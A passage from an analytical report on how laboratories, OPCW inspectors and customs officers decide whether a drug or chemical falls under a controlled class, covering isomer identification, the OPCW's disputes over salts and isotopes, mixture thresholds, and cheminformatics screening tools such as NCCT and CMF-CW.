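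*Utilization of Machine Learning for the Differentiation of Positional NPS Isomers*, from 2022, describes three stimulants that differ only in where a methyl group is attached to a ring. At that time, Dutch law placed 4-MMC on List I, for hard drugs, and 3-MMC on List II, for soft drugs, and did not control 2-MMC. If a laboratory could say only that a powder was one of the three, the court could not have told whether the defendant had committed a serious offence, a lesser one or none.

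A laboratory therefore has to tell isomers apart only if the law treats them differently. A class entry removes many of these distinctions, but it creates another between isomers just inside the class and those just outside it. Some software already comes close to sorting substances as the fentanyl class requires. Adeoye and Jackson describe a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that separates fentanyl relatives modified in one place from those modified in two. The program sometimes misidentifies where a molecule was modified. This error would not change the substance's legal status if the statute lists both the actual place and the reported one, but it could if the statute lists only one of them.

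Lawmakers can also restore the need to tell members of a class apart by treating some of them separately. Each time the government removed a harmless substance from the fentanyl class, or moved a useful medicine to a lower schedule, laboratories would need a way to distinguish that substance from isomers still in Schedule I. GAO notes that differences in scheduling may lead to different charges and penalties. Listing a substance individually can add work even if the penalty stays the same, because the DEA gives each listed substance its own code number, and a record that uses the code has to identify the exact isomer.

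Very large classes are a problem for laboratories that must be ready for any member. A crime laboratory can wait to see which members of a class turn up on the street, but a laboratory that checks for nerve agents has to prepare for those nobody has used yet. When the OPCW's scientific advisers discussed how large the Convention's newest chemical families should be, some thought the widest version might go too far. According to the OPCW's report of the meeting, the number of chemicals that its designated laboratories have to handle would "increase dramatically".

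### What courts and accreditors accept

American evidence law has no general rule that a chemist must use a reference standard. Under *Daubert*, federal judges consider a method's error rate, whether scientists have tested it, and whether they generally accept it. NMR should do well on testing and acceptance, since chemists have used it for decades to prove the structures of new molecules. A program whose first answer is right 38% of the time would be very weak evidence by itself, but it could still help the chemist choose which standard to order.

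Accreditation mostly covers methods rather than individual drugs. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory to validate the methods it develops, which means proving that they work for their intended purpose. It does not require a physical sample of every substance, although an accreditor's additional rules or the laboratory's own manual may. A laboratory could validate an NMR method on known compounds and then use it on an unknown one. GAO found that validating a new technology for accredited casework can take a year.

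Practitioners who rely on mass spectrometry are stricter about requiring a reference sample. The Center for Forensic Science Research and Education (CFSRE), an American nonprofit, runs NPS Discovery, an early warning programme for new drugs. In *Implementation of NPS Discovery*, Walton, Logan and Krotulski (2026) call high-resolution mass spectrometry the most accurate tool for this work, but say that reliable reporting requires comparison with a known standard. This is consistent with the U-48800 case, where NMR supplied evidence that a mass spectrum could not.

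A laboratory can also report only as much as it has proved. CFSRE's 2020 report *Fluorofentanyl* compared a sample with an ortho-fluorofentanyl standard. The spectra matched and the exit times were close, at 6.49 and 6.35 minutes. The laboratory reported fluorofentanyl but stated that it had not determined whether the sample was the ortho version. That would probably be enough for a conviction under the American class entry, but a similar report on one of the three stimulants would not have been enough under the old Dutch lists.

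### Delays and costs

Manufacturers can take up to a few months to develop reference standards for a new drug, and only a few companies in the United States sell them. Officials at almost half of the state and local laboratories told GAO that they had trouble getting standards, and some laboratories have to choose which ones to buy because of the cost. One manufacturer supplied approved laboratories with free kits of standards for emerging drugs under a contract that expired in September 2024.

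To keep up with new drugs, Walton and colleagues added 113 drug standards to the early warning programme's library in 2023 and 2024, more than the 50 to 100 they had planned. *Emerging Novel Psychoactive Substances (2020–2025)* cites United Nations figures of 44 newly described drugs in 2023 and 101 in 2024. The programme had a federal grant of nearly $1 million for those two years, which also paid for other research. A county laboratory has to buy standards out of its routine casework budget.

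New methods also take time. NIST scientists told GAO that they took four months to develop a rapid screening method and another year to validate it. Small changes to an existing method can take minutes. One local laboratory needed a month to separate the drug PCP from a closely related compound. Software that tells isomers apart takes much longer to develop. One university group has spent three to four years on a program that works with the mass spectrometers laboratories own, and expects to need another three to five before it can be built into standard laboratory software.

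Sharing methods could save some of this effort, but laboratories have been slow to adopt one that the DEA released in December 2024. The method identifies more than 300 substances in a single 15-minute run, and the agency released it partly to help laboratories compare their results. Of the 18 laboratories outside the DEA that answered GAO's questions about it, nine had not heard of it, six were not interested and three were interested. Those that were not interested said that they had particular needs or that the method would require too many changes. The method was still fairly new, so more laboratories may adopt it as they learn about it.

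GAO did not measure a national backlog, but it described several causes of delay. A customs laboratory in Nogales, Arizona, has only one gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer and sends its samples elsewhere when the machine fails. A local laboratory doesn't develop new methods because it has too few staff and too many cases. Federal agencies sometimes send samples to state laboratories because those laboratories are faster. One state laboratory estimated that it spends millions of dollars a year on these samples, for which it isn't reimbursed. The DEA says its own laboratories now analyse most evidence within 28 days, but GAO could not verify that figure.

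These delays matter more if the law requires a known sample. *Graph Machine Learning Can Estimate Drug Concentrations in Whole Blood*, from March 2026, describes how forensic toxicologists sometimes identify a rare drug by screening, then decide whether it is relevant enough to justify buying or commissioning a reference standard. If only a match with a standard counts as proof, a laboratory that decides not to get one has in effect treated the substance as uncontrolled.

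## Do variants of a listed chemical share its status?

Identifying a chemical beyond doubt does not always settle its legal status. In 2000 and 2001, diplomats, chemists and customs officials disagreed over whether the listings in the Chemical Weapons Convention also covered certain variants of the listed chemicals, though nobody disputed the variants' structures.

The answer depends on the kind of variant. The Convention's members treat a salt of a listed chemical as covered only if the schedules mention its salts. The OPCW's scientific advisers think that versions with different isotopes, or with the same atoms arranged differently in space, share the listed chemical's status, but their advice isn't binding. Mixtures are subject to percentage limits. Any of these is still a chemical weapon if someone intends it as one, so disagreement about a variant's status affects declarations, inspections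 and trade but not the ban.

### Salts and free bases

Many scheduled chemicals can form salts with acids, and chemists call the original form the free base. Crack cocaine, for example, is a free base, while powder cocaine is usually the hydrochloride salt. A salt has its own CAS number and different physical properties from its base, but users of the chemical normally find no essential difference between them.

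For that reason, most members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, concluded in the late 1990s that the Convention should treat the two forms alike. Carpenter, the Board's vice-chairman and a former Monsanto executive, pointed out in 1999 that drug control had long worked this way, since a ban on morphine also applies to morphine sulphate. A dissenting view was that the conclusion might need more data. The OPCW's Director-General accepted the majority's conclusion and recommended that the member states endorse it, but the states postponed the question until May 2000.

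A list of drug precursors from INCB (2026), the body that monitors the UN drug treaties, gives factors for converting a salt's weight into the weight of pure base. The factor for ephedrine hydrochloride is about 0.82, so 100 kg of the salt counts as about 82 kg of ephedrine. But the comparison with drugs helps the Board less than it seems to, because the drug treaties expressly include salts, while the Chemical Weapons Convention includes them in some entries and doesn't mention them in others.

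### The Handbook dispute

In May 2000 the OPCW's secretariat produced a *Handbook on Chemicals* to help governments recognise activities they had to declare. The secretariat had searched the CAS registry and other databases for salts with possible commercial uses, and included the ones it found. In November it asked the World Customs Organization, which runs the Harmonized System, to confirm the customs codes in the Handbook.

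The World Customs Organization's *Classification of Certain Chemical Products Relating to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001), a working paper for the committee that decides on such codes, reports that a scientific subcommittee went through the Handbook in January 2001. The Handbook contained 932 chemicals, although the customs papers gave the total as 929 until Mexico corrected them. When the results reached the main committee in May, one delegate objected that the Convention might not cover some of these chemicals. The committee postponed the whole list until November and asked the OPCW about the doubtful items, which its report had marked with asterisks.

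The European Community replied in July that the OPCW was divided. By its account, the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, had taken the view in May 2000 that salts like the marked ones were not covered. The secretariat still held the opposite view and had put it in a Handbook that neither the Council nor the full Conference of member states had adopted. The Community therefore wanted the customs list to contain only chemicals that everyone agreed were covered. Japan asked the committee to delete 11 products, eight with asterisks and three without. Mexico seemed to regard all 932 as covered.

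The OPCW secretariat gave a different account in its letter to the customs organization. It said that member states had debated the question for some time without reaching a firm decision. Some had reservations about including the salts, while others had already listed them in their declarations. The secretariat stressed that the Handbook had no legal status and created no obligations. It had included the salts because a shipment of one might alert a government to another activity it had to declare, and it wanted to keep them in until there was a clearer consensus.

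These accounts are compatible if the Council's opinion was not a formal decision. In that case, neither the opinion nor the Handbook had changed what the schedules covered.

The text of the schedules settles some cases. Entry 2.B.12, a neighbour of the entry with eight members, expressly covers "corresponding protonated salts", and the secretariat noted that nobody could dispute their inclusion. The entry for nitrogen mustards, a family of blister agents in Schedule 1, doesn't mention salts. The secretariat also described the entry for V agents, a family of nerve agents, as contentious. This is puzzling, because the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 1 Chemicals* includes salts in that entry. The argument may have been about other products, such as adducts, which are compounds formed by combining two or more substances.

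The customs organization's staff suggested that the committee give codes to everything in the Handbook, on the understanding that a code was technical advice and did not endorse a chemical's inclusion. They made an exception for two possible adducts, which might not belong in the customs chapter for organic chemicals, and wanted the subcommittee to look at these again. The committee therefore had to decide in November whether to offer codes for the marked items, and could leave their status under the Convention to the OPCW. According to the Government of Madhya Pradesh's *Reference Guidelines on Chemicals*, a later edition of the Handbook follows a World Customs Organization recommendation, so the two organizations continued to cooperate.

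Customs officials did not need to worry much about salts because customs rules already cover them. Under the 2022 edition of the Harmonized System, published by the World Customs Organization, an inorganic salt of an organic base belongs under the same heading as the base. A hydrochloride and its free base therefore share a heading even if only one of them is a scheduled chemical.

### Where the salts question stands

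The states have largely won this argument. The OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2002) notes that a group of government experts had disagreed with the Board's majority. By 2008 the experts' view had become settled practice. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2008) explains that member states do not consider a salt covered unless the schedules specifically list it, and that they rejected the Board's advice "on regulatory grounds".

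In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), the Board repeated that there was no scientific reason to treat a salt and its base differently. But in *Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition*, Board members Timperley, Forman and colleagues noted on the schedules that salts of nitrogen mustards and of saxitoxin, a shellfish toxin, are not included.

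The states have the better reading of the text. The negotiators included salts in several entries, which suggests that they left them out of the others on purpose, or at least that a company reading the schedules could reasonably think so. But the Board has the better argument about the treaty's purpose, as saxitoxin shows. According to the OPCW report of 2008, the negotiators wanted to list the salt that an earlier weapons programme had used. The CAS number they put in Schedule 1 belongs to a form of the free base, so a strict reading of the entry excludes that salt.

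In the Board's view, a factory that makes an unlisted salt may still have to declare the scheduled free base, depending on the amount, if it handles the base at some point while making the salt.

### The advice of 2016

Isotopes and stereoisomers raise a similar problem. Isotopes are forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Researchers sometimes build a molecule with an unusual isotope so that they can trace it, which is called labelling. Stereoisomers differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space, and some are mirror images of each other.

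Some people had argued that "methyl" in the schedules means a methyl group with ordinary hydrogen, so a version of a listed chemical with heavy hydrogen would fall under a different schedule or none. A chemist would probably find this far-fetched, but Timperley and colleagues point out that regulators without scientific training may apply the schedules. The Director-General asked the Board for advice.

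In the OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016), the Scientific Advisory Board said that the "molecular parent structure" should determine whether a schedule covers a variant of a chemical. If a schedule covers a chemical, it should also cover all its isotopically labelled forms and stereoisomers, whether or not they have their own CAS numbers.

The Board's main example was sulfur mustard, the blister agent known as mustard gas, which Schedule 1 lists with the CAS number 505-60-2. About 95% of its molecules contain sulfur-32, the most common sulfur isotope, and the rest contain heavier ones. A version made with sulfur-35 has a different CAS number, 6755-76-6, and the versions with sulfur-33 and sulfur-34 have none. If the listed number decided what the schedule covers, any ordinary batch would contain a small share of molecules that were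 not scheduled on their own. A government could then claim it was free to stockpile an isotopically labelled version, which the Board thought would violate the spirit of the Convention. The Board counted sulfur-35 among the natural isotopes. It is radioactive and occurs naturally only in traces, but the argument also holds for sulfur-34.

The Board used the incapacitating agent BZ as its example for stereoisomers. Schedule 2 lists BZ with one CAS number and no structural drawing, but BZ has two mirror-image forms, each with its own CAS number. In dogs, one form is at least 20 times as potent as the other. The Board still recommended treating them equally, partly because an ordinary batch contains both. Like other structural rules, the Board's rule doesn't require a separate test of effects, so it includes the weaker form.

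Very few scheduled chemicals have a CAS number printed in the treaty, so an official who checked only the printed numbers would miss almost all of them. At a briefing for diplomats in July 2016, OPCW staff counted 55 CAS numbers in the Convention's annex, of which three were for chemicals that are not scheduled and 52 for chemicals that are. The OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022) contains up to 35,849 scheduled chemicals, about 700 times as many, and the OPCW warns that the database cannot be exhaustive.

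The advice probably has little effect on industry. Labelled forms and separated stereoisomers are expensive and hard to make, and the Board found that laboratories use them mainly in small amounts for research on protection. The advice could still determine whether such a laboratory needs a licence.

### What force the advice has

The Convention set up the Board to give specialised advice, and the Board cannot amend the schedules or impose its reading of them on a government. Changing the schedules requires a proposal from member states under Article XV. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records one such proposal, which the United States, Canada and the Netherlands made in October 2018 and the Conference acted on in November 2019. The 2016 advice did not go through this procedure. A government that relies only on the printed CAS numbers is therefore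 ignoring expert advice but not a decision of the Conference.

The Board later softened its wording on CAS numbers. In 2016 it wrote that they should not be used to determine whether a schedule includes a chemical, but its 2018 report describes them as "not the only means" of doing so. The recommendation on labelled forms and stereoisomers stayed the same.

A government can give the advice legal effect in its own country. Since April 2017, Britain has used a chemical's molecular structure to decide whether someone needs a Schedule 1 licence for it. Timperley and colleagues explain that officials acted on the Board's advice and also consulted government scientists, lawyers and the people who would need licences. The policy covers labelled forms and stereoisomers, and goes further than the 2016 advice by including salts. A British laboratory may therefore need a licence for a saxitoxin salt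 that the Convention's members don't regard as a scheduled chemical.

British officials immediately made exceptions to the wider rule for test kits for shellfish poisoning, which contain saxitoxin, and for some cancer treatments that contain very small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals. They also exempted contaminated clothing and environmental samples that might contain traces. The Australia Group's export controls already cover isotopically labelled forms and stereoisomers whatever their CAS number, so a British exporter has to apply much the same rule under both regimes.

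### Mixtures and concentration limits

Mixtures are another reason not to rely on CAS numbers. Past weapons programmes filled munitions with a mixture of two kinds of mustard, both in Schedule 1. The mixture has its own CAS number, which is not in the schedules. The two chemicals are still regarded as scheduled when mixed, but a computer that searches a customs form for listed numbers would not find a match.

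Weak mixtures are harder to deal with, because a scheduled chemical may be a minor ingredient of an ordinary industrial product. If any trace counted, governments would have to collect data on many harmless products. The Convention's negotiators left the limit open, and each government chose its own. *The CWC at Three* (Kelle, 2000) reports that the United States required a declaration only when a mixture was more than 80% scheduled chemical. An American company therefore did not have to declare a mixture that was 75% scheduled chemical, while a competitor abroad might have had to declare the same product.

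In May 2000 the member states agreed on a common limit. From January 2002, they would have to declare mixtures containing more than 30% of a chemical in Schedule 3 or in part B of Schedule 2. Kelle thinks the delay gave the United States time to change its law. The states asked the Scientific Advisory Board to study limits for the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2, and later adopted separate guidelines for them.

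The limits for trade with countries outside the Convention were much lower. A product could go to such a country only if it contained no more than 1% of a chemical from part A of Schedule 2, or 10% of one from part B. Consumer goods packaged for retail sale or individual use were exempt.

Suppose a company makes an industrial cleaning fluid that is 20% a Schedule 2 precursor. The company doesn't have to declare the fluid, because the concentration is below the 30% threshold for declarations. But it can't sell a drum of the fluid to a factory in Egypt, which has not joined the Convention, because the threshold for those sales is 10%. The precursor is a scheduled chemical in both cases, but each duty has its own concentration threshold.

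### From declaration to sample

Each member state collects figures from its companies and declares them to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit some of the sites to check. The requirements depend on the quantity of a chemical as well as its concentration. According to a summary of the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a plant usually has to handle more of a chemical to qualify for inspection than to require a declaration. For many smaller plants, the company's own classification may therefore be the only one. Inspectors can also carry out a challenge inspection of any site if another member state suspects a violation.

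At a declared plant, inspectors can compare the company's records with its equipment and, if necessary, analyse a sample with a portable gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, the usual instrument in forensic chemistry. A factory sample may contain dozens of compounds with overlapping signals, so a program called AMDIS separates the signals and compares each one with the OPCW Central Analytical Database, a library of spectra that the organization has checked.

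The software has two modes. In the open mode, inspectors can see everything the instrument has recorded. In the restricted mode, they see only matches with the library, so a company can let them test a sample without showing them the rest of its recipe. Company staff had worried about revealing recipes during the trial inspections before the Convention came into force. The Board concluded in 2002 that the method met the Convention's needs without threatening commercial secrets. In 2008 it still considered the method fit for purpose, although the equipment was heavier and the analysis slower than it would have liked.

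The restricted mode protects secrets but misses anything that is not in the library, including members of a chemical family that nobody has measured. The Board has therefore repeatedly asked governments to submit more data. A group of specialists evaluates each spectrum before it enters the library. The group receives the data at least six weeks before it meets, and then recommends which spectra the OPCW should add (OPCW, 2019).

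That group also approves data on chemicals that are not scheduled. A match therefore identifies the chemical, but an inspector still has to check whether a schedule covers it.

Ordinary analysis doesn't distinguish mirror-image forms, so under the 2016 advice inspectors don't have to run a test that requires special equipment. An isotopic label changes the masses the instrument records, and the Board recommended adding spectra of labelled forms to the library where they are available.

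Salts are harder to distinguish from the base. Gas chromatography usually gives the same result for cocaine hydrochloride and cocaine base, because both reach the detector as the base. The same is probably true of many scheduled chemicals. If so, a match with a scheduled free base could also come from a salt that the states have left off the schedules, and inspectors would need another test or the company's records to tell which it was. The Board's rule would remove the need for this extra step.

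### Off-site laboratories and toxins

When on-site analysis can't settle a question, the OPCW can send samples to designated laboratories, and the Convention requires at least two of them to analyse each sample. The laboratories must take part in regular proficiency tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). They also analyse samples from investigations of alleged chemical attacks, including samples from victims.

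Toxins have caused more trouble than small molecules for both the laboratories and the people who define the entries. Ricin, a protein from castor beans, is in Schedule 1, but it has several natural forms, and mutation can produce new ones. The Board proposed counting every form as ricin as long as the molecule's two chains remain linked. The Conference accepted the Board's related finding that castor oil factories should not have to report under Schedule 1, but did not adopt the proposed definition.

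Even with an agreed definition, a laboratory might find that the chains were still linked although the molecule had lost its shape and was no longer toxic. A protein is also too large for the inspectors' usual instrument to analyse. In 2008 the OPCW was unsure which of its designated laboratories could analyse toxins, and ten years later the Board was still urging it to strengthen their ability.

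## Can border officers apply a class definition?

OPCW inspectors visit a plant with an instrument and a library of spectra. A customs officer usually has only the shipper's paperwork, and typically has "just seconds" to decide whether a substance is a concern, according to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*. (The Stimson Center is a research institute in Washington that has worked on chemical screening with Costanzi and Koblentz.)

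Few officers could apply a class definition themselves in that time. Software can do it for them if the shipper has described the chemical accurately. If the description is false, officers need a detector or a laboratory, and most portable detectors can identify only substances already in their libraries.

### The name, the number and the code

Suppose a drum arrives at a port with a form listing its contents as N-(2-chloroethyl)-N-(1-methylethyl)-2-propanamine, an example from the Stimson Center's *Using Emerging Technologies to Reduce Proliferation Risks*. The chemical is a nerve agent precursor in entry 2.B.10 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which covers "N,N-Dialkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr) aminoethyl-2-chlorides and ...".

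The two names have little in common. To match them, an officer would have to know that "1-methylethyl" means isopropyl, one of the four groups in the brackets, and that "2-propanamine" accounts for a second isopropyl group. The family has ten members, from the same combinations as entry 2.B.11 but with no exemptions. The Australia Group lists this member individually, but under another name, so a text search of its list would fail too.

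A CAS number would help with the synonyms, but more than half a dozen variants of this chemical have their own numbers, and the form may not include one. McAllister and Holt, in *Strengthening Global Customs to Prevent Chemical Diversion*, want governments to require both CAS numbers and systematic chemical names in customs declarations. The systematic name would matter more for a class entry, because a newly invented member may not have a number yet. A computer can often interpret systematic names that most officers can't.

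HS codes are less precise. The system has 5,612 six-digit subheadings for all traded goods, according to the Green Growth Knowledge Partnership's *POPs and Border Control* (2025), a report on a workshop for customs and environmental officials. The OPCW's database holds more than six times as many scheduled chemicals. Many chemicals therefore fall under subheadings labelled "other", and an officer who held everything under one of those codes would mostly stop ordinary products.

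New codes also take effect only about every five years, and the next set is due in 2028. In the meantime, governments can add their own digits, as the EU did to separate the flame retardant HBCD from the other chemicals in its subheading.

Longer national codes don't always solve the problem. On a Chinese list of 54 precursors, which the compliance service ChemRadar reproduces, two chemicals share one ten-digit code, while the solvent xylene has four codes. According to a note on the list, the controls follow the product names and the codes are only for reference. The World Customs Organization's *Materials for the classification of chemical products* also states that the organization's committee has not officially decided some of the codes given for controlled substances.

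*Twelfth Meeting of the Chaudfontaine Group* (European Studies Unit, University of Liège, 2023) covers 12 tools for trade compliance, including a table that links export control classifications to the EU's customs codes. An officer can use such a table to decide which codes deserve attention, but not to decide which drums to inspect.

Trade records suggest that chemical shipments are often misidentified or misreported. The OPCW compares what exporting and importing countries declare for chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3. For 2019, it found discrepancies in 581 of the 817 transfers above the declaration threshold, or 71%. The share had risen to 75% by 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *MATCH 2.0*. These figures are weak evidence of how often officers misidentify a chemical, since countries may also count quantities differently or have weak reporting systems. The OPCW has historically resolved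 less than 15% of the discrepancies, so nobody knows how many began with a misidentified chemical.

### The decision to hold

Officers never look at most declarations in detail. At the workshop, Daniel Cardozo, a chemical engineer who used to work for the World Customs Organization, described a typical automated system. Software identifies controlled goods from the codes on the form, checks for a licence and sorts shipments into channels. Green means immediate release, yellow or orange means that someone reviews the documents, and red means a physical inspection. A chemical from a controlled family with an "other" code and an unfamiliar CAS number could go straight into the green channel.

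Making the filter stricter can produce more false alarms than real ones, because controlled chemicals are rare. Suppose a customs service receives 5,000 chemical declarations a day, and ten are for controlled chemicals. If its check wrongly flags 1% of the rest, officers will get about 50 false alarms and at most ten real ones. Even if the check never missed a controlled chemical, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of the other declarations for real alarms to outnumber false ones.

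Delays cost companies money, so officers are under pressure to hold a shipment only if they have a very good reason. A name that resembles one on the list is probably not a good enough reason. A reliable match with a control entry is a better one, although the shipment may still be legal if the exporter has a licence.

### Matching structures instead of names

*Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2020) proposed having a computer compare molecular structures so that officers would not have to compare names. A project by the Pistoia Alliance, a group of pharmaceutical and technology companies, had already led to two commercial programs that check molecules against drug laws.

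The Stimson Center and Costanzi's group at American University built a prototype called the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) with money from the Canadian government. A user enters a name, a CAS number or a text code for a structure, or draws the molecule. The software converts this into a two-dimensional structure, standardises it so that different forms of one chemical look the same, and searches a database for matches.

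The database contains one structure for each individual entry. For a family, it contains a single drawing of the core and the permitted groups, which chemists call a Markush structure. The core of 2.B.10 is a nitrogen atom joined to a chain of two carbon atoms that ends in chlorine. The software finds that core in the declared chemical, then checks the two branches on the nitrogen. Both are isopropyl, which is a permitted group, so the chemical belongs to the family. The user gets the answer in seconds without needing to know what isopropyl is.

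The OPCW's own database instead lists the known members of each family individually. It can't return a match for a member that nobody has entered, whereas a Markush structure covers new members automatically.

The prototype held eight control lists, according to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023). Four were the Convention's schedules, the Australia Group's precursor list, the list in the World Customs Organization's guide to strategic trade, and the chemical section of the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement (a group of states that coordinate arms and dual-use exports). The other four came from sanctions law: an EU list for Syria, EU and British lists for Russia, and an American list for Russia and Belarus. Without such a tool, an exporter might have to check a chemical against each list separately.

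The standardising step raises a legal problem. Costanzi and his co-authors wanted the software to treat all salts, stereoisomers and isotopically labelled versions of a chemical as equivalent. This gives the right answer for 2.B.10, which expressly includes salts. But the Convention's members don't regard a salt as covered unless the schedules mention it, so treating every salt this way would wrongly include some. Programmers could fix this by writing a separate rule for each entry, but a government would first need to tell them which reading of the schedules to use.

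A chemical structure also isn't enough to determine whether a shipment needs a licence. For example, the limits for mixtures depend on concentration, and the structure doesn't show whether a drum is 5% or 95% precursor.

### The 2022 tests

The team tested the prototype in June, October and November 2022. A research centre in Canada's defence department also arranged for a response team to use it in CAPEX 2022, an exercise in which Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States practise for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The responders ran the tool on a laptop during a simulated chemical emergency and suggested improvements for a web version. This was a useful trial of the software under stress, but emergency responders have different information from a customs officer working from forms.

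Two other tests came closer to customs work. The Stimson Center's *Cheminformatics* project page lists a "hybrid test" with the Canada Border Services Agency, which the team wrote about in March 2023. The Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024) reports that the team also tried the tool on information from real customs declarations, which it had selected at random and anonymised.

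The developers concluded that the tool could quickly find matches "under the right circumstances", but that frontline officers could not use it directly. It could not pick out the chemical's name from the other details on a declaration, and it handled only one query at a time. It was also hard to use and ran only on a computer with commercial software and a downloaded database.

The most serious weakness was in converting names and numbers into structures. Testers had to look up chemicals in outside databases such as PubChem before they could search successfully. An officer with only seconds to spare can't do this, and one without chemical training may not know which result to choose. Getting from a customs form to a structure was therefore harder than comparing that structure with a family definition.

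The Stimson Center's account of the tests doesn't give the share of declarations that the tool classified correctly. The account supports the claim that software can apply a family definition, but it can't be used to estimate how many shipments the tool would wrongly flag or miss at a busy port.

### From prototype to web application

By mid-2026 American University had released a successor, Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists (CMF-CW), a free web application that Costanzi wrote from scratch. It uses its own software to convert names and other identifiers into structures, then compares them with the individual chemicals and families on control lists, including the Convention's schedules, the Australia Group's precursors and the Wassenaar munitions list.

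Unlike the prototype, CMF-CW doesn't require users to install anything or buy a commercial program. American University's description doesn't mention reading declaration forms or checking them in batches, which a customs service would need to screen every shipment. CMF-CW currently seems best suited to an exporter, a licensing official or an officer who has already singled out a suspicious drum.

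Customs and trade control officials from 13 countries took part in Stimson Center workshops in March and April 2024. They wanted tools that their offices could afford and that would work offline. CMF-CW is affordable, but because it is a web application, it probably doesn't work offline. The officials also saw an advantage in running the check when a shipper submits its documents, before the goods reach an officer.

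That last suggestion is probably the best answer to the time pressure. If the shipper's system rejected any name it could not convert into a structure, the shipper, who knows the most about the chemical, would have to correct the name before the goods moved. The officer would see only the matches and the unresolved cases. A customs service would need the identifiers that McAllister and Holt want to make mandatory, and software that can read thousands of forms a day.

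Costanzi and colleagues rely on such software when they argue for adding families of chemicals to the Australia Group's list. The evidence supports their argument for honest exporters. A company that enters the right structure can learn in seconds that its product belongs to a controlled family, even if nobody there has read the schedules. This helps considerably because suppliers may not realise that a precursor they sell is controlled. But the software can't detect a smuggler who declares a controlled chemical as a harmless solvent, because it checks only what is declared.

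### Opening the drum

If an officer doubts the form, someone has to examine the contents. Officers at U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) carry portable infrared and Raman spectrometers, which identify a substance by how it interacts with light. Raman instruments can work through some sealed containers, but only transparent ones. A steel drum has to be opened, and Cardozo advised officers to consult specialists before opening one.

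Both techniques work best on fairly pure substances, so they are more useful for a drum of industrial chemical than for a street powder containing several drugs. They are much less useful for a controlled chemical in a finished product, such as a flame retardant in plastic foam.

GAO found in 2026 that field instruments can be less accurate in practice than laboratory ones, partly because of user error. Scientists said untrained officers may put too much sample into a portable mass spectrometer, which slows it down and can contaminate later tests. Officers may also misread a result if they don't know an instrument's limits, especially when the drug is new. Manufacturers say they are working on simpler interfaces.

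Test strips also vary in quality between batches. DEA officials told GAO that officers can reduce some errors by following the manufacturer's instructions and also testing samples known to contain the drug or to be free of it. Four of the state and local laboratories GAO consulted are in places that discourage officers from using strips in the field because of doubts about safety or reliability.

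Few error rates from field use are available, and the best-known ones come from the police, not customs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on data from Florida's state laboratories. Of the evidence that police had recorded as methamphetamine, 21% was not methamphetamine, and about half of that 21% was not an illegal drug. Police forces at the time relied heavily on cheap colour tests, so a modern spectrometer may do considerably better. The figure also covers only positive results, so it doesn't measure how often officers let a real drug through.

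Gaps in an instrument's library are still the main problem for a class entry. CBP officers at an international mail facility had this problem when fentanyl was unfamiliar to them, according to WCO News, the World Customs Organization's magazine. They sent samples to a regional laboratory, where the samples waited in a queue.

Some newer instruments detect a pattern that members of a class share. The makers of one portable mass spectrometer spent 18 months developing an algorithm that, they told GAO, can quickly detect whether a sample contains a fentanyl analogue without a reference spectrum for it. Researchers have also trained a program to recognise new fentanyl analogues from Raman spectra. These methods are promising for border work because an officer needs only enough evidence to hold a parcel. A court would need more, since not every relative of fentanyl fits the statutory class.

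Customs services are still looking for better equipment. In *Field Chemical Identification Tools*, a notice to industry that closed in June 2026, the Canada Border Services Agency asked for information on portable devices that can identify drugs, precursors and explosives.

The final step is to send a sample to a laboratory, if the country has a suitable one. Once a chemist has worked out the structure, she can enter it into matching software, which can reliably determine whether the substance belongs to the family. But Cardozo said that officials have only a few hours to detect a controlled substance during trade, and a laboratory may not get to the sample for days. An officer often has to choose between releasing the drum and delaying it on weak evidence.

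### Warning the importing country

Drug precursor controls reduce the burden on border officers by starting before the goods leave. Under the UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking, a government can ask to be told in advance about exports of listed precursors to its territory. INCB, which monitors the drug treaties, runs a system for these notices called PEN Online. An official in the exporting country enters the chemical, the quantity and the companies involved. An official in the importing country can then check whether the buyer is genuine and object if it isn't.

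Governments have sent about 500,000 notices since 2006, and recipients have viewed 85% of them, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). That leaves about 75,000 unviewed. The system covered more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025 (UN News, 2026).

A notice can expose a false buyer even if the chemical's description is accurate. In March 2025, governments used the notice system to stop 3 tons of a fentanyl precursor that had come under international control only the previous December, according to the United Nations in Ukraine. If the chemical had not been listed, no treaty would have required the exporting country to send a notice.

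Two other INCB systems cover some of what the treaty lists leave out. PEN Online Light, launched in 2022, lets governments voluntarily exchange notices about unlisted chemicals. They had sent about 2,400 by July 2025. Investigators in different countries use the Precursors Incident Communication System to tell one another about seizures and suspicious shipments. An officer who wouldn't recognise a new precursor by name may learn from a colleague abroad what it looked like and who sent it.

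### Listing precursors in groups

Traffickers have responded to the lists by using "designer precursors", close relatives of controlled chemicals made specifically to avoid the controls. In 2022 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs encouraged governments to control groups of related chemicals as well as individual ones, which INCB welcomed. On 3 December 2024, two series containing 16 designer precursors for amphetamine-type drugs came under international control, along with two fentanyl precursors.

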